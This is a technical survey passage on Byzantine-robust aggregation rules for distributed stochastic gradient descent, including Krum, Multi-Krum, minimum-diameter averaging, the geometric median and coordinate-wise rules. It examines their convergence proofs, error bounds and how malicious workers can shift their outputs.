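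2. *The loss settles.* Inside the bounded region, the expected increase in Q in one round is at most a constant times γₜ². These increases have a finite sum, so Q(wₜ) converges.
3. *The gradient vanishes.* The direction condition now implies that the sum of γₜ‖∇Q(wₜ)‖² is finite. A separate argument shows that ‖∇Q(wₜ)‖² converges. If its limit were positive, the sum would be infinite, because the learning rates add up to infinity. The limit must therefore be zero.

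Blanchard and colleagues state that their analysis uses only Krum's (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. But the first stage of the proof uses the angle between E[F] and g, which the direction condition does not bound by itself. The theorem still holds for Krum because its expected output lies in the ball around g. A proof for another rule would have to establish the same fact or use a different argument.

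Roberts and Smyth (2022) give such an argument in *A Simplified Convergence Theory for Byzantine Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They start from the one-step inequality for L-smooth losses, so they need the inner product rather than the angle, and only the second moment. They also drop the assumption about distant parameters. They note that this assumption excludes neural networks with softmax outputs, which have flat regions far from the origin. Their convergence result is weaker in exchange, showing only that the smallest expected gradient norm over the first K rounds tends to zero as K grows.

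The proof also shows that if the learning rate falls as t⁻ᵖ, with p between 1/2 and 1, the smallest expected gradient norm over K rounds falls at least as fast as K^(−(1−p)/2), up to a constant. With p close to 1/2, this is nearly K^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes about 16 times as many rounds. Ordinary SGD has the same worst-case rate on non-convex losses, so the attack affects the constants rather than the rate. The largest permitted starting step is proportional to 1 − sin α. Other things being equal, this limit is a third as large for a rule whose sin α is 0.8 as for one whose sin α is 0.4.

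All these results are about the gradient, not the loss. If the loss is convex, a zero gradient identifies a global minimum. A neural network's loss is not convex, so its gradient can also be zero at a poor local minimum or at a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Blanchard and colleagues consider it generally hopeless to prove convergence to a local minimum for such losses, even on a single machine.

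### Why the condition fails near a stationary point

The theorem concludes that training approaches *stationary points*, where the true gradient is zero. But at such a point the theorem's fourth assumption becomes s ≤ k sin α · 0, so every honest gradient must also be zero.

Honest gradients rarely behave this way. Suppose that half the training examples have loss (w − 1)²/2 and the other half (w + 1)²/2. The average loss is smallest at w = 0, where the two kinds of example have gradients −1 and +1. The true gradient vanishes because they cancel, not because they are small. For batches of one example, the true gradient is w and the standard deviation is 1 everywhere, so the VN ratio is 1/|w|. With k = 0.5, the guarantee weakens as training proceeds:

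| Length of the true gradient | VN ratio | sin α | Guaranteed share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 1.00 | No valid angle | None |

Larger batches shrink the region without a guarantee, but only slowly. With b examples per batch, the standard deviation here is 1/√b, so the condition holds as long as |w| is greater than 2/√b. Making the region a tenth as wide therefore requires batches 100 times as large.

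The exception is a model that can fit every example perfectly. Each example's gradient is then zero at the solution, so the variance vanishes along with the true gradient, but their ratio may still settle above k. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) lists vanishing variance among the assumptions of earlier proofs that are often violated in practice.

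Blanchard and colleagues recognised the problem. They interpret their theorem as showing that the parameters reach a basin where ‖∇Q(w)‖ ≤ s/k and the loss is "almost flat". Inside the basin, Byzantine workers can exploit the honest workers' noise to bias the output. This interpretation is sensible, but the theorem does not prove it, because the theorem assumes the VN condition everywhere.

Guerraoui and colleagues supplied a formal version when they studied workers that add noise for privacy. They require the VN condition only where the true gradient is longer than a threshold η (not the η of Blanchard and colleagues). With a smooth loss, bounded gradients and learning rates γₜ = 1/√t, they prove that

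min over t ≤ T of E‖∇Q(wₜ)‖² ≤ max{η², C(1 + log T)/√T}

for some constant C. As T grows, the second quantity vanishes and η² remains. If the honest standard deviation never exceeds s, the threshold can be s/k, which matches the edge of the basin. The bound applies to the best round, not the last one. Byzantine workers may push the model back out of the basin after it arrives, and the server does not know which round was best. A short gradient also does not mean that a minimum is near, since a loss can have wide plateaus.

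Roberts and Smyth's theorem has the same problem. It does not include the VN condition, but it assumes that the rule satisfies the direction condition with the same α in every round. They point out that proving this for rules such as Krum or the geometric median requires a similar condition on the noise.

### A demand on the honest workers in every round

Both s and g describe honest gradients, so the VN condition doesn't restrict what attackers send. But the tolerance constant depends on f, the number of Byzantine workers the server prepares for. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* notes that a larger f requires a lower VN ratio. This requirement applies even if no worker misbehaves. An engineer can lower the ratio by using larger batches, but not by detecting attackers better under the same rule.

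The server cannot reliably measure the ratio during an attack because it knows neither the true gradient nor which workers are honest. Engineers can estimate the ratio in a trial run without attackers, but an attack may move the model to different parameters, where the ratio may be higher.

The convergence proof requires a low ratio in every round, not just on average over training, because it applies the direction condition to each round separately. If the ratio exceeds k in one round, the expected update is not guaranteed to go downhill. The moment condition may still limit the update's length, but the proof provides no way to offset a bad round with good ones.

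The VN condition is sufficient for the direction condition, but not necessary. The median of three numbers, for which k is about 0.71, shows this. Suppose an honest gradient is 1 with probability 0.99 and 101 with probability 0.01. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is about 9.95, so the VN ratio is almost 5, seven times the tolerance. But both honest values are always at least 1, so the median is too, whatever the third worker sends. The inner product of the expected output with the true gradient is therefore at least 1 × 2 = 2, which is half of g² = 4, so the rule meets the direction condition with α = 30°.

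Researchers rely on the VN condition because, as Guerraoui and colleagues say, it is the only existing way to test a rule for (α, f)-Byzantine resilience in theory; no necessary condition is known. In the privacy experiments, training reached reasonable accuracy even when their relaxed version of the condition failed. Guerraoui and colleagues suggest that the condition may be stricter than it needs to be, and that the known attacks may be weaker than the worst possible one. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. When the condition is violated, resilience is therefore unproven, even if training withstands the known attacks.

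### What a correct average direction leaves open

The definition allows many individual steps to go the wrong way. Suppose a rule outputs 3g in half the rounds and −g in the other half, so that half the updates move uphill. The average output is exactly g, so the direction condition still holds with α = 0, the best possible value. The second moment is 5‖g‖², so the output is not excessively long either.

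With loss w²/2, w = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the good update lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.245 and the bad one raises it to 0.605. The average is 0.425, so training makes progress over many rounds. But the guarantee is of little use to someone who stops after a bad round or needs every version of the model to work.

Defenders of the definition can reply that ordinary SGD also takes uphill steps when a batch is unrepresentative. *Supplementary proofs* adds that the expectation is only over the honest workers' random samples, not over attacks, so the Byzantine workers may follow the worst possible strategy. The moment condition also makes very long steps rare, because the probability that the output is longer than m is at most E‖F‖²/m². Shrinking learning rates then limit the total damage. These are good arguments for long training runs with decreasing steps, but they do not bound the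 damage in a particular round.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) argue in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that convergence is not enough in high dimensions, because an attacker can choose which stationary point the model approaches. Suppose a model has a million parameters and each coordinate of an honest gradient has a standard deviation of 0.01. An honest gradient then typically lies about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 from the true gradient. A Byzantine worker can send a vector that matches the true gradient in every coordinate but one and differs by 10 in that coordinate. This vector is no farther from the true gradient than a typical honest one, but the altered coordinate is off by 1,000 standard deviations.

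If the VN condition holds, this displacement is less than k times the length of the true gradient, but it can still be very large for the parameter the attacker has chosen. *Supplementary proofs* illustrates how an attacker could steer the model towards a bad local minimum by using a direction in which the honest workers agree. The final gradient may then be zero, as the convergence theorem guarantees, even though the model performs poorly.

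El Mhamdi and colleagues responded with Bulyan, a rule that limits the attacker's freedom in each coordinate. *Supplementary proofs* calls the corresponding guarantee *strong Byzantine resilience*. It requires every coordinate of the output to be, on average, within a constant times 1/√d of some honest gradient's value in that coordinate. *Weak* resilience requires only convergence to a stationary point. The stronger guarantee blocks the one-coordinate attack, but Bulyan still needs a low VN ratio because it inherits its (α, f)-Byzantine resilience from the rule it is built on.

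## Rules that compare whole gradients: Krum, Multi-Krum, minimum-diameter averaging and the geometric median

Krum, Multi-Krum, minimum-diameter averaging and the geometric median treat each gradient as one point in d-dimensional space. They measure distances between the points and limit the influence of any that lie far from the rest. Each rule's tolerance constant k comes from a bound on the distance between the rule's expected output and the true gradient g.

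### Krum

A simple alternative to averaging is to output the submitted vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the submitted vectors. Blanchard and colleagues show that two Byzantine workers can defeat this rule. One sends a distant vector, which pulls the mean towards it, and the other sends the resulting mean. The rule always selects this second vector because the mean is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances. In the seven-worker example, if the two Byzantine workers send −100 and −15.85, the mean of all seven gradients is −15.85, so the rule outputs that value.

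Krum avoids this by ignoring distant vectors when it scores each gradient:

1. For each gradient, the server finds the n − f − 2 other gradients closest to it, called its *neighbours*.
2. The gradient's score is the sum of its squared distances to these neighbours.
3. The server outputs the gradient with the lowest score.

With n = 7 and f = 2, each gradient has three neighbours. If both Byzantine workers send −10, the scores are:

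| Gradient | Squared distances to its three neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.04, 0.09, 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 1.1 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.09, 0.16, 0.25 | 0.50 |
| −10 (each) | 0, 112.36, 118.81 | 231.17 |

Krum outputs 1.1. It would also output 1.1 against the pair −100 and −15.85, because all three neighbours of 1.1 are honest.

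The server computes the distance between every pair of gradients and then sorts n lists of distances, which takes time of order n²(d + log n). For large models this is proportional to n²d.

The proof requires n to be at least 2f + 3. If n were only 2f + 1, each gradient would be scored on its distances to its f − 1 nearest neighbours. The f Byzantine workers could then all send the same vector, however far from the honest gradients, and each would have a score of zero. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether 2f + 2 workers would be enough.

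### Why Krum's expected output stays near the true gradient

Let s again be the standard deviation of an honest gradient. The expected squared distance between two independent honest gradients is 2s². Blanchard and colleagues state that ‖E[F] − g‖ ≤ η(n, f)s, where

η(n, f)² = 2 [ n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2) ].

Krum's tolerance constant k is therefore 1/η. The proof compares Krum's output with the average of the output's honest neighbours, and each part of the formula comes from one step:

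1. *An honest gradient wins.* Its expected squared distance from the average of its honest neighbours is at most 2s². The winner could be any of the n − f honest workers, and the proof adds up the bounds for all of them. This gives the term n − f.
2. *A Byzantine gradient wins.* Its score is then no higher than that of any honest worker. It has at least n − 2f − 2 honest neighbours, so its mean squared distance from them is at most an honest worker's score divided by n − 2f − 2.
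3. *The honest worker's score is limited.* Up to n − f − 2 of its neighbours are honest, and each contributes about 2s². Up to f are Byzantine. But an honest worker has f + 1 non-neighbours, so at least one of those is honest, and every Byzantine neighbour is at least as close as that worker. The proof does not know which honest worker it is, so it adds up the distances to all n − f − 1 candidates.
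4. *Any Byzantine worker could win.* The proof adds up the bounds for all f of them, which multiplies the result of the previous two steps by f.

For n = 7 and f = 2, η is about 7.3. It grows as √n if f stays fixed, and as n if f is a fixed share of the workers. Adding honest workers can therefore make the VN condition stricter. This happens because the derivation of η adds up the bounds for every gradient the rule could select, although the rule selects only one.

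The proof also assumes, without justification, that the average of the winner's honest neighbours has expected value g. This is true for honest workers chosen in advance, but Krum chooses neighbours based on their gradients. In the earlier example, an honest gradient is 1 with probability 0.99 and 101 with probability 0.01. The true gradient is 2, but the gradients of the winner and its neighbours are almost always 1.

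A different argument closes the gap. The winner's score is at most that of any particular honest worker, which is at most the sum of that worker's squared distances to n − f − 2 other honest workers. The expected value of this sum is 2(n − f − 2)s². Dividing by n − 2f − 2 bounds the expected squared distance between the winner and the average of its honest neighbours. The expected squared distance between that average and g is at most (n − f)s²/(n − 2f − 2), since the honest workers' squared errors add up to (n − f)s² on average. Combining the two distances gives

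‖E[F] − g‖ ≤ s (√(2(n − f − 2)) + √(n − f)) / √(n − 2f − 2).

The bound is smaller than the published one whenever f is at least 1. For n = 7 and f = 2, it is 4.7s instead of 7.3s. With f fixed, it approaches (1 + √2)s, or about 2.4s, as n grows. Blanchard and colleagues had asked whether the factor η could be reduced.

The moment condition also follows from Krum's score. If Krum selects a Byzantine gradient, that gradient must lie close to some honest gradients, so its length is at most a constant times the sum of the honest gradients' lengths.

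An attacker can still influence Krum's output despite its guarantee. Suppose both Byzantine workers in the example send 0.61. Each one's nearest neighbours are the other, at distance zero, and the honest gradients 0.6 and 0.9. Its score is therefore 0.084, just below the score of 0.09 for 1.1, so Krum outputs 0.61. The update points the right way but is 38% shorter than the honest mean of 0.98. Even when nobody attacks, Krum outputs one worker's gradient and discards the rest, so it gets little of the noise reduction that averaging provides.

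### Multi-Krum

Multi-Krum reduces this waste by averaging the m gradients with the lowest Krum scores, which the server calculates once. In the example with m = 3, it averages 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 and outputs 1.0. This greatly reduces the variance, but not by exactly a factor of m, because the server chose these gradients for being close together and they are not independent.

Blanchard and colleagues first proposed a slower version of Multi-Krum that runs Krum, removes the winner and repeats until it has m gradients. It takes m times as much computation and needs n − m to be greater than 2f + 2, so it cannot be used with seven workers and f = 2. They left open whether the one-pass version is resilient. Damaskinos and colleagues used the one-pass version in AGGREGATHOR with m up to n − f − 2, and *Supplementary proofs* gives a proof that it is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient.

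The main argument is that each of the m gradients stays, on average, in a cone around the true gradient. A cone with an angle below 90° is convex, so it also contains the average of any vectors in it. But the derivation does not fully support the stated result, whose constant divides by m where the derivation gives n − 2f − 2. With n = 7, f = 2 and m = 3, the constant is about 5.0 with m as the divisor and 7.3 with n − 2f − 2. The derivation also assumes that a selected Byzantine gradient has the lowest score, although its score may be only the m-th lowest.

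The alternative bound for Krum resolves both problems. By the same ranking argument as for Zeno, the i-th lowest score overall cannot exceed the i-th lowest honest score, so the selected gradients' average score is at most the honest workers' average. The rest of the argument for Krum still applies, so the bound of 4.7s also holds for Multi-Krum with seven workers.

AGGREGATHOR also estimates how much Multi-Krum slows training when there are no Byzantine workers. The error of SGD after a fixed number of steps is roughly proportional to 1/√m when the server averages m gradients, so Multi-Krum's speed relative to averaging all n gradients is of order √(m/n). With n = 19 and f = 4, m can be 13, which gives 0.83.

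To measure how much these rules slow training, Damaskinos and colleagues trained an image classifier with 1.75 million parameters on CIFAR-10, using 19 workers and no attack. Ordinary TensorFlow reached half of its final accuracy in 3 minutes and 9 seconds. Multi-Krum took 19% longer, Bulyan 43% longer, and plain averaging inside AGGREGATHOR 7% longer. With batches of 250 examples, even the median, which uses far less of the submitted information, needed no more updates than averaging. The team therefore attributes Multi-Krum's delay to computation on the server, not to noisier gradients.

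Aggregation took 27% of Multi-Krum's running time. This share would be smaller for a model whose gradients take longer to compute. Setting f higher made each round faster, because the rule adds up fewer distances and averages fewer gradients, but it slightly slowed Multi-Krum's overall progress. In a separate test where one worker sent corrupted data, TensorFlow diverged, whereas AGGREGATHOR trained about as well as TensorFlow did without corrupted data.

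### Minimum-diameter averaging

Krum scores each gradient separately, whereas minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) selects a group of gradients that lie close together. The *diameter* of a group is the largest distance between any two of its members. The server examines every group of n − f gradients, chooses the group with the smallest diameter and outputs its mean. In the example, the five honest gradients have a diameter of 0.7, while any other group of five includes −10 and has a diameter of at least 11. MDA therefore outputs 0.98, the mean of the honest gradients.

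The rule needs only n ≥ 2f + 1, the weakest requirement possible. It also averages more gradients than Multi-Krum, so it discards less of the honest workers' computation.

Finding the group is difficult because there are n!/(f!(n − f)!) groups to compare. That is 21 groups for seven workers with f = 2, and 3,876 for 19 workers with f = 4. El Mhamdi and colleagues, who call the rule Brute, consider 57 workers with f = 27, which gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ groups. At a billion groups per second, one round would take more than five months. The server only needs to calculate the n(n − 1)/2 distances once, so model size does not affect the search.

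The server can search faster by testing whether some group has a diameter of at most D. It picks any two gradients farther apart than D and must remove at least one of them. It tries both choices and repeats, which creates at most 2ᶠ cases because it may remove only f gradients. For f = 27, this is about 134 million cases for each value of D, and a binary search finds the smallest diameter after testing at most 11 values. The time still grows exponentially with f, so MDA suits systems that expect few Byzantine workers.

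To prove that MDA works, let D be the diameter of the set of n − f honest gradients. This set is one of the groups that the server examines, so the chosen group's diameter is at most D, whatever the Byzantine workers send. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (2020) states this bound as a lemma. The chosen group has more than f members, so at least one is honest. Every member lies within D of that honest gradient, and so does the group's mean. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, which uses MDA to combine workers' gradients, gives this short version of the proof.

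Farhadkhani and colleagues obtain a tighter bound by comparing the output with the honest mean. The chosen group differs from the honest group in at most f places, where a Byzantine gradient has replaced an honest one. Both the replacement and the original lie within D of an honest gradient that belongs to both groups, so they are at most 2D apart. Each replacement moves the mean by at most 2D/(n − f), which gives

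‖F − honest mean‖ ≤ 2fD/(n − f).

In the example, the output must be within 0.56 of 0.98, so it is always positive. If f is small compared with n, Byzantine workers can change the output only slightly.

Turning this into a VN condition requires a bound on D in terms of s. Guerraoui and colleagues give the condition √8 f/(n − f) · s < ‖g‖. The inequality above yields the left side if D is √2 s, the typical distance between two honest gradients. But D is the *largest* distance between any two honest gradients, which is close to the typical distance if the noise is spread evenly over very many coordinates, as it may be in a large model.

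In low dimensions, the condition can be too weak. Suppose there are 101 workers, 50 of them Byzantine, and each honest gradient is a single number drawn from a normal distribution. D then averages about 4.5s. The Byzantine workers can all send a value just under D below the lowest honest gradient, and MDA will group them with that gradient. The expected output is about 6.7s too low, whereas the published constant allows an error of only 2.8s. For any distribution, E[D] ≤ √(2(n − f)) s. Using this bound replaces n − f in the published condition with its square root. For seven workers and f = 2, the condition becomes 2.5s < ‖g‖ instead of 1.1s < ‖g‖.

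MDA is also useful without a server. In *approximate agreement*, machines exchange vectors over several rounds until their vectors nearly coincide, and each machine can apply MDA to the vectors it receives. *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity* (2026) cites a proof by Cambus and Melnyk that each round cuts the diameter of the honest vectors by at least a third if n > 4f and all messages arrive on time. If messages can be delayed indefinitely, the known guarantee requires n > 7f, and each round cuts the diameter by at least a fifth.

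### The geometric median

The geometric median does not select gradients at all. It is the point z that minimises

‖z − g₁‖ + ‖z − g₂‖ + … + ‖z − gₙ‖.

Squaring these distances would give the mean, where a vector's pull grows with its distance. In the geometric median, every vector pulls with the same strength, however far away it is, so the f Byzantine workers cannot outweigh the n − f honest ones by sending longer vectors. In one dimension, the rule is the ordinary median, which is 0.9 in the example.

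A short calculation turns this into a guarantee. The sum of distances at z is no larger than the sum at g. Moving from g to z can shorten the distance to each Byzantine vector by at most ‖z − g‖. It must also leave each honest gradient at a distance of at least ‖z − g‖ − ‖gᵢ − g‖. Substituting these two limits into the comparison gives

(n − 2f)‖z − g‖ ≤ 2 × (sum of ‖gᵢ − g‖ over the honest workers).

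On average, each term on the right is at most s, so ‖E[F] − g‖ ≤ 2s(n − f)/(n − 2f). The VN condition is therefore

s/‖g‖ < (n − 2f)/(2(n − f)),

which makes k equal to 0.3 for seven workers and f = 2. Replacing g by zero in the same argument shows that the output's length is at most 2/(n − 2f) times the honest gradients' total length, which proves the moment condition. The rule works for any f below n/2, and the server doesn't need to know f to run it.

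No general formula gives the geometric median, so the server has to approximate it. The Weiszfeld iteration starts from some point, such as the mean, and repeatedly takes a weighted average:

z_new = (Σᵢ gᵢ/‖z − gᵢ‖) / (Σᵢ 1/‖z − gᵢ‖).

Gradients nearer the current point receive larger weights. In the example, the iteration starts at −2.16 and moves to −0.54, 0.30 and 0.64 in its first three steps, then continues more slowly towards 0.9. Each step takes time proportional to nd, so the total time depends on how many steps the server needs. A slow implementation can take up most of the training time, as it did in the DRACO comparison.

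In their 2017 paper, *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Chen, Su and Xu used the *geometric median of means* to reduce the effect of noise in honest workers' gradients. The server divides the workers into groups, averages the gradients within each group and takes the geometric median of the group means. Unlike in DETOX, workers in the same group use different data, so the server cannot take a vote within the group, and one Byzantine worker can spoil its group's mean. There must therefore be more than 2f groups.

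Larger groups have less noisy means, but there are fewer of them, so Byzantine workers can corrupt a larger fraction. With 100 workers and f = 5, the bound above gives an error of at most 2.1s without grouping. With 25 groups of four, each group mean has a standard deviation of s/2, and at least 20 of the 25 groups are free of Byzantine workers. The bound falls to 1.3s. With 11 groups, the smallest number allowed, the bound would be larger than without grouping.

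The Weiszfeld formula divides by zero if the current point lands on a gradient, and it becomes unstable nearby. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) smooths the formula by replacing each distance ‖z − gᵢ‖ with the larger of that distance and a small constant ν. Gradients within ν of the current point then have equal weights. If ν were larger than every distance, the rule would reduce to the mean and lose its robustness, so ν must stay small. Each step is still a weighted average, which participants can compute with a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the total to the server.

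### How the rules compare on the same gradients

The table shows what each rule outputs for three sets of seven gradients, with two Byzantine gradients in each set. The first two sets contain the usual honest gradients. The third contains the widely scattered honest gradients 4, 2, 1, −0.5 and −1.5.

| Rule | Usual gradients, attackers send −10 | Usual gradients, attackers send 0.61 | Scattered gradients, attackers send −1.5 |
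|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of honest gradients | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Krum | 1.1 | 0.61 | −1.5 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 3 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −1.5 |
| MDA | 0.98 | 0.74 | −0.8 |
| Geometric median | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.5 |

All four rules handle the obvious attack well. The subtle attack shortens the update under Krum, Multi-Krum and MDA but does not reverse it. In the last column, where the VN ratio is far above any tolerance in the proofs, every rule moves the parameter in the wrong direction. This shows how a small cluster can outweigh scattered honest gradients, although a single round doesn't disprove a guarantee about averages.

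### Why distance is a weak test in high dimensions

The distances between gradients explain why the one-coordinate attack described earlier gets past these rules. If the noise is spread over many coordinates, independent noise vectors each have length about s and are nearly perpendicular. By Pythagoras' theorem, two honest gradients are about √2·s apart.

Suppose a Byzantine worker sends g + v, where v is a shift it chooses. This vector is about √(s² + ‖v‖²) from every honest gradient. If v is shorter than s, the Byzantine vector is closer to each honest gradient than the honest gradients are to one another. Krum therefore gives it a better score than an honest gradient, and the distances do not reveal the shift.

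Colluding workers can go further by sending identical vectors. Each then has f − 1 neighbours at distance zero and n − 2f − 1 honest neighbours, while an honest gradient has n − f − 2 neighbours at a distance of about √2 s. Comparing the two scores shows that Krum selects the shifted vector as long as

‖v‖ < s √((n − 3)/(n − 2f − 1)).

The limit is √f s when n is 2f + 3, the smallest number of workers that Krum allows. For seven workers and f = 2, this is √2 s.

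If the attacker puts the whole shift into one coordinate, the possible error in that coordinate grows with √d, because s = σ√d when each coordinate has standard deviation σ. The table gives approximate limits for seven workers and f = 2, and applies them to the earlier model with a million parameters and σ = 0.01. The Byzantine workers attack the geometric median by sending very distant vectors in the chosen direction, since staying close doesn't help them.

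| Rule | Shift in the output | Shift in one coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.4s | 14 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 3 | 0.94s | 9.4 |
| MDA | 0.4s | 4 |
| Geometric median | 0.4s | 4 |

Even the smallest of these shifts is 400 times the standard deviation of the honest gradients in that coordinate. MDA and the geometric median limit the damage better than Krum, but their errors also grow with √d.

El Mhamdi and colleagues used this leeway to build an attack that made image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, perform poorly. Damaskinos and colleagues argue that such attacks require a lot of computation, because the attacker must find a vector that is both harmful and acceptable to the rule. They estimate about 10²⁰ operations per step for 100 workers, a billion parameters and a precision of 10⁻⁹, and suggest that Multi-Krum may be enough against attackers with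 no more resources than the server. Their estimate assumes that the attacker solves an optimisation problem. Estimating the honest mean and adding a shift takes only about nd operations, although this shift may do less harm.

If the noise is large enough, the attacker can also use the leeway to reverse the whole update. If v points in the direction of −g and is slightly longer, the result is a short vector that points directly against the true gradient, and Krum accepts it if ‖g‖ is below the limit on ‖v‖. The attack from *Fall of Empires* does this by having all Byzantine workers send the honest mean multiplied by a negative number.

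Yan, Chaudhari and Kleinrock (2024), in *dSTAR*, tested Krum against this attack with 25 workers, 35% of them Byzantine, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Krum's accuracy was 88.2% without faults, 40.8% under this attack and 88.2% under the "a little is enough" attack. Yan and colleagues were testing Krum as a competitor to their own rule, which also uses data held by the server. Still, the contrast shows that a rule's resistance to one subtle attack is weak evidence that it will resist another.

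Larger batches reduce s and therefore every limit in the table, but they do not remove the factor √d, so Bulyan also applies a coordinate-by-coordinate check to the gradients that a rule such as Krum selects.

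## Coordinate-by-coordinate rules and Bulyan

A server can handle each parameter separately instead of comparing whole gradients. For each of the d coordinates, it combines the n submitted values, which are numbers it can sort, into one. The d results form the output vector.

### Four rules

Four rules of this kind recur in the literature:

- The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value in each coordinate.
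- The *trimmed mean* discards the f lowest and f highest values and averages the other n − 2f.
- *Meamed*, short for "mean around median", averages the n − f values nearest the median.
- *Phocas*, named after a Byzantine emperor, averages the n − f values nearest the trimmed mean.

Meamed comes from *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) and Phocas from *Phocas* (2018), by the same three researchers.

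In the seven-worker example, the sorted values are −10, −10, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. The median is the fourth, 0.9. The trimmed mean drops both copies of −10 along with 1.1 and 1.3, and averages the other three to get 0.83. Meamed and Phocas both keep the five honest values and output their mean, 0.98.

The median and the trimmed mean shift towards the attackers' values because they treat both ends of the list alike. Two false values at the bottom move the middle of the list down to the second-lowest honest value. The trimmed mean removes the two false values, but it also removes the two highest honest values. The shift is limited, however. Whatever the two Byzantine workers send, the median stays between 0.9 and 1.1, and the trimmed mean stays between 0.83 and 1.13.

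Meamed and Phocas discard the f values farthest from the centre, whichever side they are on, so they remove the obvious attack completely. They lose this advantage when the attackers stay close. The table uses the same three sets of gradients as the comparison of Krum, MDA and the geometric median:

| Rule | Usual gradients, attackers send −10 | Usual gradients, attackers send 0.61 | Scattered gradients, attackers send −1.5 |
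|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of honest gradients | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.83 | 0.84 | −0.33 |
| Meamed | 0.98 | 0.84 | −0.8 |
| Phocas | 0.98 | 0.74 | −0.8 |

Phocas does worst in the middle column. It starts from the trimmed mean, 0.84, which is closer to the low cluster than to 1.1 and 1.3. It therefore discards those two honest values and keeps both false ones.

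### How far attackers can move the output

Suppose the honest values in a coordinate follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two Byzantine workers among seven can lower the median by about 0.5σ on average, and the trimmed mean by about 0.55σ, by sending very low values. In the earlier model with a million parameters and σ = 0.01, they can therefore move the median by about 0.005 in any one coordinate, whereas they could move a single coordinate of MDA's output by 4.

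But attackers can move every coordinate of the median at once. A shift of 0.005 in each of a million coordinates has a length of 5, which is half the standard deviation s of a whole gradient and slightly more than MDA's limit of 4. The median prevents attackers from concentrating the error in one parameter, but it does not reduce the largest possible total error, so the proof that it is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient still needs a VN condition.

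For the trimmed mean, Xie and colleagues bound the expected squared distance from the true gradient. If the server cuts c values at each end, where c is at least f, then

E‖F − g‖² ≤ 2(c + 1)(n − f)s²/(n − c − f)².

A short argument gives this bound for c = f:

1. In each coordinate, the trimmed mean lies between the mean of the n − 2f lowest honest values and the mean of the n − 2f highest. Each of these two groups leaves out f honest values.
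2. The group's total error is the total error of all n − f honest values minus that of the f left out. Summed over the coordinates, the expected square of the first is (n − f)s². The expected square of the second is at most f(n − f)s², even if the omitted values are the most extreme ones.
3. The square of a difference is at most twice the sum of the two squares, which gives 2(f + 1)(n − f)s². Dividing by (n − 2f)² turns the total error into the error of a mean.

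For Phocas, which averages the n − c values nearest the trimmed mean, the bound is

E‖F − g‖² ≤ [4 + 12(c + 1)(n − f)/(n − c − f)²]s².

With n = 7 and c = f = 2, the bounds are 3.3s² for the trimmed mean and 24s² for Phocas, although Phocas did better against the obvious attack. The gap between the bounds is due more to how they were proved than to the rules themselves. When f = c = 0, Phocas is the plain mean, which has a squared error of s²/n, but the bound for Phocas never falls below 4s².

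Xie and colleagues use these bounds to prove a different kind of convergence result. With a smooth loss and a small constant learning rate, the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over the run, is at most the bound plus a term that vanishes as the run gets longer. The theorem does not require the VN condition, but it does not rule out training stalling once the true gradient is about as short as the rule's error.

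In their experiments, they trained a digit classifier with 20 workers, six of which sent the negative sum of the correct gradients multiplied by 10²⁰. Phocas trained as if there were no attack, Multi-Krum was slightly worse, and the trimmed mean converged to a bad solution because it leans toward the attackers. If the server cuts six values at each end, it keeps the eight of the 14 honest values that are nearest the attackers' values. With normal noise, this shifts each coordinate by about 0.65σ against the sign of the honest sum, which reverses coordinates where the true gradient is small compared with the noise. When the six workers sent random vectors instead, the trimmed mean was only slightly slower than training without an attack.

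### Error rates for a fixed amount of data

The bounds above compare the output with one honest gradient. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, instead asked how accurate the final model can be when the workers hold a limited amount of data. In their setting, each of n workers holds a fixed set of N examples and, in every round, computes its gradient on all of them. Let p = f/n be the share of Byzantine workers. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, they proved these error rates:

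| Rule | Error rate | Assumption on each coordinate of an example's gradient | Must the server know a bound on p? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | p/√N + 1/√(nN) + 1/N | Bounded variance and skewness | No |
| Trimmed mean | p/√N + 1/√(nN) | Sub-exponential tails, so that very large values are rare | Yes |

Both results require smooth losses. The error is the distance from the best parameters if the expected loss is strongly convex, the excess loss if it is only convex, and the smallest norm of the true gradient reached during training if it is non-convex.

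A gradient averaged over N examples has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√N. The first term is the bias from the Byzantine workers, which is this standard deviation multiplied by the fraction of workers that are Byzantine. The second term is the ordinary sampling error of all nN examples. The median has an extra 1/N term because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. Averaging more examples makes the distribution of a worker's gradient more symmetric, so this difference shrinks faster than the standard deviation.

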